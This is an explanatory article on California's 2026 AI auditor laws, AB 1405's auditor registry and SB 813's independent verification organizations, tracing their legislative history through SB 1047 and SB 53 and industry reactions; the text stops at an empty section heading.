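# How California's 2026 AI auditor laws fit the state's frontier AI regulation

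## AI audits and California's path to regulating frontier AI

On September 9, 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors. SB 813 lets the state designate auditors with expertise in assessing AI risks as "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). Neither law requires companies to hire an auditor. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), both define a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. What an auditor checks therefore depends on the company's obligations under other California laws. For the largest AI developers, the main one is SB 53, a 2025 law on catastrophic risks from the most powerful models.

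From January 1, 2029, auditors must register before they can offer covered AI audits. For companies, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes the law as a "voluntary flexible framework". The title of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* therefore wrongly suggests that the audits themselves are compulsory.

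### What an AI audit is

An audit is an independent check against criteria set in advance. The auditor collects evidence (documents, logs, interviews, and sometimes tests of the system itself), compares it with the criteria, and reports to people who cannot check for themselves, such as shareholders or a regulator.

Audits of software long predate the current AI industry. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a staff briefing for legislators, describes American Airlines' booking program, which the company extended to other airlines in the 1980s. An audit found that the program listed American's flights first even when they were longer or more expensive. The company's president did not deny this to congressional investigators, and defended the extra business as the reason for building the system.

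Unlike a biased ranking of flights, much of what matters in a modern AI system is not visible in its results. The committee's staff point out that anyone can check whether a calculator adds correctly, but an outsider who sees only a college admissions algorithm's decisions can hardly work out how much weight it gives to essays and grades. Companies also tend to treat the design as a trade secret. One way around these problems is to give auditors internal access and have them examine the company as well as the program.

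An internal control is a procedure or system that a company uses to make sure it follows a rule or its own policy. Examples include a requirement that a named manager approve each release and a log of everyone who has opened the files that hold a model's parameters. Financial auditors have examined such controls for decades, and the 2026 laws apply the idea to AI.

A developer's policy might be to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to have a senior manager review the results before release. In a compliance audit, the auditor asks for the test records, checks their dates against the release date and interviews the manager. In a capability evaluation, specialists test the model itself by asking it dangerous questions and measuring how much help it gives. A developer that follows a weak policy exactly could pass the audit and still release a dangerous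 model, and one that skips its own review could fail the audit even if its model is harmless. Covered AI audits are compliance audits, although an auditor will need some of the evaluator's skills to judge whether a company really did a test and did it competently.

Certification differs in that a certifier grants a status, and the law or the market then attaches consequences to it. SB 813 began as a certification bill. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 version would have given a developer civil immunity for harms from an AI model if a private "multistakeholder regulatory organization" chosen by the Attorney General had certified the model. Such a large reward would give developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. By July 2026 the bill's author had accepted a much weaker rule, under which a court could treat an audit as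 relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit.

### The audit mandate of 2024 and its veto

California's legislature first tried to require outside audits for frontier AI in 2024, with State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Both SB 1047 and the later SB 53 set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations during training. SB 1047 added a cost test, so it initially covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, along with some costly adaptations of them.

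The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer to write a safety and security protocol, build the ability to shut its model down completely, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". That term covered weapons that cause mass casualties. It also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes by a loosely supervised model, if either caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

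The audit clause would have required the developer, from January 1, 2026, to hire a third-party auditor every year to check its compliance with all of those duties. The auditor would have had access to unredacted materials. The report, signed by the lead auditor, would have had to cover the developer's steps to comply, any failures, and the internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of compliance had real authority. The developer would then have published a redacted copy, and the Attorney General could have asked for the full one. Auditors who deliberately or recklessly broke the rules would have faced civil penalties of up to $10 million in total for related violations.

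Two features of this clause help explain what came later. First, the requirements to be audited included the ban on releasing a model with an "unreasonable risk". Auditors would have had to judge how dangerous the model was as well as review paperwork, which would have made a compliance audit close to a capability evaluation. Second, the Government Operations Agency, which oversees much of California's internal administration, would have had until January 1, 2027 to write binding rules for the audits, a year after the audit duty began. Until the agency issued those rules, auditors would have had only "best practices" to follow, in a field with few of them.

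Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) said the bill fell short of a "flexible, comprehensive solution" to catastrophic risks. According to Xinhua's summary, Newsom objected that it set stringent standards by model size without properly considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Neither objection was about audits. The objection to size did not last, since the law he signed a year later uses the same 10^26 threshold, though it imposes much lighter duties.

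### The expert report and SB 53

Alongside the veto, Newsom asked outside experts to help the state develop "responsible guardrails". They became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, described the group as academics and industry experts. The group published its final report in June 2025. According to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025), its recommendations dealt with basing policy on evidence, weighing transparency against security risks, and finding the right level of regulation for a fast-moving field.

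The report also recommended third-party assessment, and legislators acted on that advice in two quite different ways. First, in 2025, Wiener amended a new bill, SB 53, to require annual third-party audits of whether developers were complying with their own safety protocols. *SB 53*, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of that version, presents the requirement as a way to carry out the working group's advice. The audit was narrower than the one in SB 1047 because it judged developers against their own protocols. The Attorney General would have received the results. The requirement would not have taken effect until 2030, to give what the committee called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow.

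The clause was dropped despite its delay of more than four years. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (September 11, 2025) lists it among Wiener's concessions to opponents. The same round of changes cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the annual revenue threshold for a "large frontier developer", the category with the heaviest duties, from $100 million to $500 million. Newsom signed the amended bill on September 29, 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document on how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require anyone outside the company to confirm that they follow it.

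SB 243, on companion chatbots, and SB 503, on AI in healthcare, also lost their audit clauses. Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill on children's use of chatbots that had included an audit clause in at least one version. In July 2026 the committee's staff wrote that no bill requiring independent audits of AI had yet become law in California.

The staff's explanation drew on a letter against AB 1405 from the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other industry groups. The groups argued that auditors needed professional standards, a duty of confidentiality and real consequences for misconduct, and that the existing supply of AI auditors was "virtually non-existent". The staff concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for who may audit and by what standards, rather than a lack of interest in audits. This reading of the letter is generous, since the groups opposed the bill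 and had their own reasons to dislike mandates. But the practical problem was real, because audits will vary widely in quality if a legislature orders them before anyone has settled who counts as an auditor.

The 2026 laws address that problem but do not yet require audits. AB 1405 took this approach early on. Its April 2025 version combined an enrollment process for auditors with minimum standards for AI audits under any state statute, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). SB 813 also follows the working group's advice, and McNerney's office says that it "codifies one of the primary recommendations" of the governor's panel. The same recommendation therefore led to both a mandatory audit, which failed in the legislature, and the voluntary system that passed.

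### Which state body does what

Four state bodies share the work, and SB 53 had given each of them a job before the auditor laws arrived.

The Government Operations Agency has the central role under the 2026 laws because it will run the registry and designate IVOs. This role was settled late. As of July 2026, SB 813 would still have had a seven-member commission inside the new Business and Consumer Services Agency write the standards. Under SB 53, the Government Operations Agency also houses a consortium that is planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research.

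The Department of Technology is part of the same agency. Every year, starting by January 1, 2027, it must advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but it cannot change them itself. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, and Wiener gave up that provision in the September 2025 amendments too. Changing the definitions would change which companies have SB 53 duties for an auditor to check.

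SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers also send the office confidential summaries of the risks they see in their internal use of frontier models. From 2027, the office must publish anonymized figures on incidents each year.

The Attorney General enforces SB 53 in court and receives reports from whistleblowers at AI companies. If either audit mandate had become law, the office would also have received auditors' findings. SB 53 does not task any of the four bodies with routinely inspecting a developer's internal controls, so they learn of problems when a company reports them, an employee speaks up, or something has already gone wrong.

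### The signing and the reaction

In a statement quoted in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), Newsom presented the two laws as a response to concerns from "recent incidents" and said that AI "must be developed and deployed with meaningful safeguards". His most urgent appeal was to the federal government, which he said "must step forward with robust, national regulations". McNerney was blunter, and described the federal government as "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks.

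OpenAI endorsed both bills on the day of the signing, as part of an endorsement of four California bills. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote that the company would rather have Congress require independent technical assessments, since federal officials could set consistent rules on assessors' qualifications and on access to highly sensitive information. Until then, Lehane argued, states could build a common set of safeguards for Congress to adopt later. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had declined to back some of the four bills before the recent jump in AI capabilities. Because the endorsement came after the legislature had passed the bills, it is better evidence of OpenAI's current position than of how the bills passed.

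The earlier support for SB 813 came mostly from outside the industry. Fathom sponsored the bill, and the Alliance for Secure AI, the philanthropic Omidyar Network and the state's Little Hoover Commission, an oversight body, wrote in favor of it. Miranda Bogen, chief technologist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits". She was predicting future legislation, since neither law makes audits compulsory at a later date.

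The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills, arguing that California was building its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still being developed. TechNet had made a similar argument against SB 813 in July, saying that competing schemes in Ohio and Connecticut could leave developers with incompatible sets of "best practices". The Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven commissioners could know enough about medicine, finance, transportation and every other field that uses AI, and wanted established standards organizations to do the work instead. TechNet and the Chamber had both signed the letter complaining that AI auditors had no standards to meet.

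## AB 1405: the registry of AI auditors

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1405 in February 2025. It is now Chapter 178 of the Statutes of 2026, and its rules begin at section 11549.80 of the Government Code. The Senate rewrote most of the bill on August 25, 2026, two weeks before the governor signed it, according to the final text and earlier drafts collected in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

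The law regulates auditors rather than AI companies. Anyone who wants to sell a covered AI audit will have to register with the Government Operations Agency, stay independent of the customer and deliver a report with the required contents.

### What counts as a covered AI audit

Under its definition, AB 1405 covers an audit "conducted to assess internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company has "implemented for an AI system or model" and that are "necessary for compliance with state law".

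AB 1405 doesn't separately define "audit", so it isn't clear whether a consultant who reviews a developer's testing program and writes an informal memo about its weak points has done one. Firms that want to avoid registering will have a reason to call their work a "readiness review", and the agency may need a regulation to stop them.

Because of the words "conducted to assess," whether work counts as a covered audit depends partly on its purpose. If two firms examine the same access log for a model's parameters, the one checking whether the developer complies with a California statute is doing a covered audit, while the one comparing the log with an international security standard at a European customer's request probably isn't.

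The phrase "internal controls, processes, or systems" excludes evaluations that only measure a model's capabilities. A laboratory that measures how well a model can plan a cyberattack doesn't need to register unless it is checking whether the developer's own testing works. The controls must also be "for an AI system or model", which excludes a company's ordinary rules on expenses or hiring.

The last phrase, "necessary for compliance with state law", is the most important and the hardest to apply. It excludes audits against federal law, foreign law or a company's voluntary promises, unless a California law requires the company to keep those promises, as SB 53 does for a large frontier developer's published framework. Regulations seem to count as state law, because auditors must list the "laws or regulations" they audit under. The word "necessary" is difficult because statutes often require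 a result and let the company choose how to reach it. If either of two controls would be enough, neither is strictly necessary. That reading would leave very little for the law to cover, so the agency and the courts will probably interpret the phrase as meaning controls that a company relies on to comply.

AB 1405 is also unclear about whether in-house auditors must register. It defines an AI auditor as a person or business that assesses an AI system "on behalf of a third party", which suggests an outside firm. But the ban on unregistered audits applies to any "person", and the definition of a covered audit doesn't mention independence. Read literally, these provisions would require a developer's internal audit department to register, and the department would then break the independence rules by auditing its own employer. Legislators almost certainly didn't intend this, since the Senate's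 analysts discussed the bill as a way to find reliable independent auditors. A regulation could resolve this.

### How the definition came to include voluntary audits

The 2025 drafts defined a "covered audit" much more narrowly, as one conducted under a state statute that required an independent third party to audit an AI system. If no such statute required the audit, the auditor didn't have to enroll.

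In July 2025 the staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that no such requirement existed, although the legislature was considering some. One was Bauer-Kahan's own AB 1018, which would have made developers hire outside auditors for automated systems used in important decisions about people. The Business Software Alliance pointed out that state law already required audits of some high-risk systems in the public sector, so the staff's statement may have been too broad. Even so, the registry would have had little use unless AB 1018 or a similar bill passed.

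The bill kept the narrow definition through two rounds of amendments in 2025. It then stalled for a year in the Senate Appropriations Committee, which released it on August 13, 2026. The August 25 rewrite replaced the narrow definition with the present one, which depends on an audit's purpose rather than on whether a statute requires the audit.

A developer might choose to hire a firm to check its compliance with SB 53. Because SB 53 doesn't require an audit, any firm could have done this work without registering under the 2025 drafts. From 2029, only a registered firm may do it. Because California requires so few audits, voluntary ones could easily make up most of the audits registered firms do in the registry's first years.

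The legislative analyses don't explain the change, but the companion bill, SB 813, is a likely reason. In *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office announced that the two legislators would amend AB 1405 and SB 813 to work together. SB 813 deals with voluntary audits, so a registry limited to compulsory audits would have been no use to it.

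The new definition may also exclude some audits that the old one covered. A future statute could require a test of an AI system's results alone, for example to find out whether a hiring tool rejects more women than men. The old definition would have covered that test as a required audit of an AI system, but the new one might not, because the test measures what the tool does rather than how the company controls it.

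### The 2029 ban and what auditors file

From January 1, 2029, nobody may "offer, sell, or conduct" a covered AI audit without registering. In the 2025 drafts, this requirement began two years earlier. The ban includes offers, so it applies to marketing as well as to the audit itself. Registered auditors must also display their registration number in all advertising for covered audits.

Until 2029, anyone can sell covered audits without registering. The agency must open the registry no later than the day the ban on unregistered auditors begins. The law allows it to open the registry earlier, and in practice it will have to, because if it waited until that day, no auditor in California could lawfully take a covered job until its registration went through.

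An auditor registers by filing its business name and contact details, any certifications it holds, a description of itself and its services in no more than 500 words, a list of the California laws and regulations it audits under, and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must refer to the standards the auditor applies, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It must also explain the basis for any claims the auditor makes about the accuracy or reliability of its methods. Auditors may black out trade secrets. They must correct the published information within 90 days of a significant change.

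Auditors in the registry list the laws they audit compliance with, which connects the registry to the rest of California's AI regulation. Earlier drafts would have had them list the types of AI system they audit instead. Under the final version, a developer that wants its SB 53 compliance audited can look for firms that list SB 53, and legislators can see which laws no registered auditor covers.

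However, the list is self-reported. AB 1405 requires no exam or minimum experience, and the agency doesn't have to check an applicant's work before registering the applicant. The agency must post a prominent notice that registration is not a state endorsement. The registry is therefore closer to a business directory with rules attached than to a professional license.

Legislators also relaxed the requirements for the operating procedure. The July 2025 draft required enough detail for an outsider to judge whether the firm's audits met industry standards, and documents supporting the firm's claims about its methods. The final law requires references to standards and a description of the basis for the claims. Customers will be able to see which standards a firm names, but perhaps not how it uses them.

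### Fees

Registered auditors will pay an annual fee, which the agency must set at or below the reasonable cost of running the program. That cost could be large for such a small field. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's analysis, the agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on the website, staff and complaints. The Assembly's fiscal staff had earlier estimated the same range for the initial cost and suggested that fees might cover later expenses.

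If 50 firms registered and their fees had to cover $5 million a year, each would pay $100,000. A large accounting firm could afford that, but a small group of AI safety specialists might not be able to. The law only caps the fees, so the agency can charge less, but the state's general budget would then have to make up the difference. Both estimates predate the August 2026 rewrite, which also made the agency responsible for investigating complaints.

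### What the report contains and who sees it

After a covered audit, the auditor must give the auditee (the company whose controls it audited) a report with at least these six parts:

- the scope and objectives of the audit
- the results, with the documents that support them
- for each deficiency, steps that would reasonably fix it, where the auditor thinks this appropriate
- whether the company has put its own safety standards and protocols in place and followed them, as far as they fall within the scope of the audit
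- the limits of the audit, including anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess and any significant gaps in evidence or access
- a signed and dated statement that the audit met the requirements of AB 1405.

The August 2026 rewrite added the part on the company's own protocols. This part could reveal more than a check of legal compliance, since a company's protocols may be stricter than the law. But it covers only what falls within the audit's scope, which AB 1405 lets the company and its auditor decide. A developer could commission an audit of its incident reporting alone and receive a clean report that never mentions its safety tests.

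The part on limits matters because AB 1405 gives auditors no right of access. If a developer withholds its test records, the auditor can turn down the job or note the gap in the report. Noting it would put some pressure on the developer if outsiders read the report, but they may never see it. The report goes to the auditee, and the law doesn't require anyone to file it with the state or, as SB 1047 would have done, to publish a redacted copy.

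Under AB 1405 a company can publish a good audit report and keep a bad one private, so the published reports will probably make the industry look better than it is. The bad ones will come out only if another law, a contract or a lawsuit forces the company to disclose them. This weakens one of the main arguments for the registry, that audits provide transparency. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff wrote that they provide some "when shared publicly".

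Auditors must keep everything they gave the auditee, and the documents that support their results, for at least ten years. If an AI system causes serious harm in 2035, an investigator with the power to demand records could still find out what an auditor told the developer in 2029.

The August rewrite dropped two protections from earlier drafts. The first was an explicit ban on knowingly making a material misrepresentation in an audit report. An auditor who lies will still break the duty to report findings objectively, so losing the ban may not matter much. The second was a section that limited when an auditor could disclose a client's confidential information. Confidentiality now depends on contracts, the professional rules that already bind accountants, and any standards the agency adopts. This omission is surprising because the Chamber of Commerce and its allies had said AI auditors needed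 a duty of confidentiality.

### Independence from the company

The company being audited normally chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please it. AB 1405 allows this, and reasonable payment for the audit does not by itself count as a conflict of interest. But an auditor must turn down a job if it has any other financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It also can't review its own work, so a firm that designed a developer's system for monitoring misuse could not audit that system.

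The rules don't limit the share of an auditor's income that can come from one client, or how many years in a row it can audit the same company. Only a few companies develop frontier models, so a firm that specializes in auditing them could come to depend on a single customer. The general rule on conflicts of interest might apply in an extreme case, though the exception for reasonable payment would make that hard to argue. The agency can add professional standards on independence, and could use them to set such limits.

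Legislators changed their minds more than once about people who move between auditors and AI companies. The original bill barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. In April 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which Bauer-Kahan chairs, amended the bill to also bar auditors from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months.

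The final law narrows the rule on former employees. A firm may not assign a person to an audit if, in the previous 12 months, that person worked for the auditee in a position with material responsibility for the subject of the audit, or took a material part in it. This is more practical than the earlier version, which left unclear whether one employee's past would disqualify a whole firm. It also lets auditors hire from AI companies, which have much of the relevant expertise.

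AB 1405 no longer bans people who work on an audit from taking a job with the auditee afterwards. They may not seek, negotiate for or accept one while they are taking part, but they may do so the day after they finish. This is a weakness because an auditor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to go easy on it, and can wait a few weeks before applying.

### An example from 2029

Suppose in March 2029 a large frontier developer hires an audit firm to check whether the developer has followed its frontier AI framework, as SB 53 requires it to do. The audit is voluntary, but its purpose makes it a covered AI audit, so the firm must have registered. One of the firm's employees is an engineer who left the developer in October 2028, after running the safety tests the audit will examine.

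The firm can take the job, but it can't assign the engineer to it until October 2029. If nobody else at the firm understands such tests, it must find someone who does or decline the job, because the law requires the team as a whole to have the necessary skills. If the engineer briefed the team without formally joining it, the firm would be relying on a fine distinction between helping with an audit and performing one, and it would still have to show that its judgment was independent. An engineer who had worked only on the developer's billing software would face no 12-month wait.

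After the 12 months, the engineer could still have a conflict of interest from owning shares in the developer or judging tests they had designed. The rules on financial interests and on reviewing one's own work apply to "the auditor", which here most naturally means the firm, so it is unclear whether they cover one employee's shares or past work. The duty of objective judgment applies in any case, and a careful firm would therefore keep the engineer away from those tests.

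If the team finds that the developer released a model before finishing the tests it promised in its framework, the auditor must include this finding in its report and, where appropriate, suggest a remedy. The auditor then gives the report to the developer. AB 1405 doesn't require either of them to tell the state. The lead auditor could accept a job with the developer the next day. The audit firm must keep its records until 2039.

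### Whistleblowers, complaints and removal

An auditor's employees are often the only people who can tell that an audit was improper. AB 1405 protects employees of a registered auditor who have reasonable cause to believe that the auditor is violating the law. The auditor may not stop them from reporting it to the Attorney General, the Labor Commissioner or the agency, or retaliate against them if they do. The auditor cannot use a confidentiality clause in an employment contract as a defense.

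The protection covers misconduct by the auditor but not by its client. In the example, a junior member of the team could safely report that the firm had assigned the engineer too early. Someone who told the Attorney General about the developer's unfinished tests would have to rely on other laws for protection.

TechNet and other industry groups called the provision unnecessary because the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act and California's Labor Code already protect employees who report wrongdoing. They also warned that overlapping rules could confuse workers. The Labor Code probably would cover many of the same reports, since breaking AB 1405 violates state law. The legislature kept the provision, which adds a specific place to send complaints.

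Members of the public can also report misconduct through the agency's website. The agency must keep these reports while the auditor is registered and for ten years afterward, and must share them with other state agencies when enforcement requires it. It doesn't have to publish them, so a company looking for an auditor may see a firm's description of itself but not the complaints against it.

After receiving a report, the agency may investigate but is not required to. It may remove an auditor from the registry for a violation and refer the case to the Attorney General or another enforcement authority. Before removing an auditor, the agency must give written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. AB 1405 sets no fines of its own, but removal would be a severe penalty for a firm that specializes in covered audits, because the firm could no longer sell them.

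The agency can investigate only registered auditors, and it can't remove someone from the registry who never registered. The law also sets no penalty for breaking the ban. The agency therefore has no direct way to stop an unregistered seller, though the Attorney General could probably sue one under the state's general law against unfair business practices.

### Accountants and audits that other laws require

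The California Board of Accountancy, which already regulates accountants, opposed the bill. In comments quoted in the Senate Appropriations Committee's analysis, the board warned of "overlapping regulatory responsibilities" and of inconsistency in who could perform audits and how.

In response, the August 2026 rewrite gave licensed accountants and their firms separate rules. They must still register, but they meet AB 1405's independence requirements if they follow their profession's own rules, including the state's Accountancy Act and the ethics code and standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Following those rules also satisfies the requirements for the six parts of the report, as long as the report covers the required subject matter. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it must notify the board, which investigates and reports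 back.

In the example, an accounting firm would look to its professional code to decide when the engineer could join the team, and AB 1405's 12-month rule might not apply. There is a reasonable case for this, because accountants have well-developed rules on independence and long experience of examining internal controls. But following the code doesn't equip an accountant to judge whether a test for biological weapons risk was any good. The separate track also exempts accountants from AB 1405's own rule on the team's skills, so they are bound only by their profession's general duty of competence.

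Under a saving clause, AB 1405 may not "impede, delay, or otherwise affect" an audit required by another statute or regulation if that requirement became operative before the "effective dates" of AB 1405. The clause could matter for the state privacy agency's audit rules. In the July 2025 draft, it would have expired on January 1, 2027, but it is permanent in the final version.

The cutoff is unclear because a California law signed in September normally takes effect the following January, here January 2027, but the registration duty begins in 2029. If another audit requirement becomes operative in 2028, an auditor could plausibly argue either way about whether the clause protects it.

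### The objections to a registry

The bill had no formal opponents when the Assembly committee first heard it in April 2025, though the Business Software Alliance had sent a letter of concern. By July, the Alliance, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other industry groups opposed it.

The Chamber objected mainly that AI auditing had no settled standards. Its coalition told the Senate Appropriations Committee that the bill would impose "mandatory" third-party audits before there were enough standards, qualified auditors or oversight. This misdescribed the bill, which required auditors to enroll but did not require anyone to hire one. The coalition also warned, more plausibly, that inconsistent audits could damage trust in both AI and auditing. Two registered firms could use different methods and reach opposite conclusions about the same developer. Both would have a state registration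 number, which many readers would take as a sign of quality despite the notice on the agency's website.

The Business Software Alliance was more concerned about fragmentation. Its letter to the committee, *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), argued that international bodies should write AI standards, as they do for other industries. An international committee had already published more than 20 AI standards, and the Alliance feared that separate Californian standards would undercut this work. It accused legislators of putting "the cart before the horse" in *BSA Calls for Workable, Risk-Based AI Rules in California* (2026).

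The Alliance instead proposed risk management programs and impact assessments, in which a company examines and documents the risks of its own AI. Companies already use impact assessments for privacy, so these would be easier to introduce. But under both proposals the company judges itself, which is the problem outside audits are supposed to solve.

After the August rewrite, the Alliance made a better argument. It said that a general framework for auditors could commit the state to audits before the legislature had decided which problems they should solve. Once California has a registry, staff to run it and firms that depend on it, legislators will find it easier to make audits compulsory. The Senate's analysts described the registry as preparation for audits that the law might require later. Supporters would probably accept this, but they disagree with the Alliance about whether the state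 should move in that direction.

The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the fullest reply to the complaint about standards, though the committee's chair was the bill's author. They pointed out that AI auditing firms such as Holistic AI and Babl already existed, largely because of a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of hiring software, and that professional bodies were training AI auditors. They added that auditors could borrow methods from other fields, such as the "claims, arguments, evidence" approach used for safety-critical systems, which sets out each claim about a system with the reasoning and evidence for it.

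New York's experience suggests that requiring audits by law brings auditors into the market. It is less informative about their quality, and a firm that checks hiring software may know nothing about the risks of frontier models. The staff also cited a KPMG survey of more than 1,800 companies, in which 91% of business leaders considered regular audits the most effective way to ensure ethical use of AI. KPMG sells audits, so this is weak evidence. The staff's best point was that developers were already testing their own systems, and this alternative was just as unregulated and less independent.

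Other supporters made more modest claims. Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, valued the registry as a place for companies to find auditors. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy called the requirements "very basic" and wanted the state to build on them. Anthropic called the bill a "simple but important step". OpenAI's support put it at odds with its trade association, the Business Software Alliance, which still listed the company as a member in its August letter on the companion bill, *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026).

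The amendments partly addressed the criticism from the Chamber's coalition that professional standards and consequences for misconduct were missing. In July 2025 legislators replaced a vague duty to follow "generally accepted industry best practices" with one to follow "widely recognized industry standards". The 2026 rewrite gave the field two more years to develop, added the rules on competence and objectivity, and gave the agency power to investigate complaints and remove auditors.

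The rewrite also limited the duty to follow industry standards to cases where "appropriate standards are available". Auditors therefore don't have to meet standards that don't exist, but the change does nothing to improve audits in areas without standards, which may include some of the most serious risks from frontier models.

The final law lets auditors use ISO, NIST and other established standards, and sets no technical standards of its own. That removes much of the immediate conflict between standards that the Alliance feared. But the agency may still adopt extra professional standards for auditors, so California could end up with its own rules.

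The industry groups still opposed the bill after the rewrite. On August 30, 2026, the Senate passed it 29 to 10, and the Assembly accepted the Senate's changes 60 to 6.

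## SB 813: independent verification organizations

SB 813 creates a second status for AI auditors that, unlike registration under AB 1405, depends on competence. An independent verification organization (IVO) is an AI auditor that the Government Operations Agency has designated as having "demonstrated expertise" in assessing the risks of an AI system or model and in identifying the metrics and methods for such an assessment.

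The law is Chapter 179 of the Statutes of 2026, codified at sections 8898 to 8898.4 of the Government Code. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the full text, which is a few pages long. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives the agency a year to prepare. Very little remains of Sen. Jerry McNerney's original plan, and some of the law's oddest wording is left over from earlier drafts.

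### Private certifiers and a defense to liability

SB 813 began as a bill on how long occupational therapists must keep patient records, as the drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. In March 2025 McNerney replaced the whole text with a proposal for "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs), private bodies that the Attorney General would designate for renewable three-year terms. Each MRO would certify AI models and applications under its own plan, which would have to cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, "malign persuasion" and models that act autonomously or escape the developer's control.

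Certification would have been an affirmative defense to claims for personal injury or property damage. A company would have defeated such a claim by proving that the model was certified when the harm occurred, even if the company had been careless. The only exception was for intentional misconduct.

The staff analysis in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes a hypothetical company that installs a certified AI application in its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not hold either the company or the application's developer liable. The Attorney General could withdraw the certifier's designation, but that would not help the family.

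The state would also have had little control over the certifiers. The Attorney General would have had to designate at least one, could not have modified its plan, and would have relied on the certifier's audit of its own independence. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the bill and hoped to become a certifier, told the committee's staff that it was one of only a handful of organizations with the necessary expertise.

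At the hearing on April 29, 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption. A court would assume that the developer of a certified model had taken due care, but the injured person could rebut that assumption with evidence. Only developers would benefit from the presumption, so the owner of the self-driving cars would have lost its protection. By January 2026, the presumption was gone too. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), which describes the bill as it stood that month, no longer lists it among the provisions.

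### The commission that legislators removed

The January 2026 version renamed the certifiers independent verification organizations (IVOs) and gave a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission the power to designate them. The IVOs would still have certified models and withdrawn certificates.

In June McNerney rewrote the bill again so that the commission would write its own standards, in two tiers. A "minimum compliance standard" would set out how to judge whether a system met California law. An "advanced safety standard" would identify systems that went well beyond the legal minimum and achieved "demonstrable outcomes". For a companion chatbot, the lower tier might have required the operator to have the protocol for suicidal users that state law mandates, and the higher tier might have required showing that the protocol worked. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's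 *SB 813* (2026) called IVOs "effectively super-auditors" because they would have applied the higher tier.

Between the committee's hearing on July 1 and the final vote on August 30, legislators removed the commission and both tiers, and gave the remaining work to the Government Operations Agency. They also changed the definition of an IVO so that it must be an expert in assessing risk, but no longer in judging whether a system exceeds the legal minimum. The final law doesn't mention certifying models, so a good report from an IVO gives a model no special legal status.

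The Senate passed the January version 31 to 7 and accepted the final version 37 to 0. The commission had attracted much of the industry's criticism, which may explain some of the difference, but the final version also contained far less.

Some reports of the signing describe SB 813 incorrectly. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* states that the bill establishes the commission and that the commission will write voluntary safety standards. That was the plan in June, but the enacted text has no commission. GovBuddy makes the same mistake in its summary, directly above the enacted text. StateScoop and McNerney's office describe the law correctly.

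SB 813 requires the agency to have its application requirements, criteria and procedures for IVOs ready by January 1, 2028, but it sets no date for the first designation and doesn't expressly order the agency to designate anyone. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, mistakenly reported that the state must certify IVOs by that date. The law applies to AI systems of any size, and its designation criteria refer to systems "in operation", although the article suggests that it covers only the testing of frontier models before release.

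McNerney's office calls the law the first of its kind in the nation, which is true only in the narrow sense that it orders a permanent IVO system. In April 2026, Virginia's governor signed a law requiring a legislative commission to study a framework for IVOs (Fathom, 2026). Connecticut's legislature then authorized an IVO pilot program, which Fathom called "the proof of concept the country has been waiting for".

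### What the agency must do by January 1, 2028

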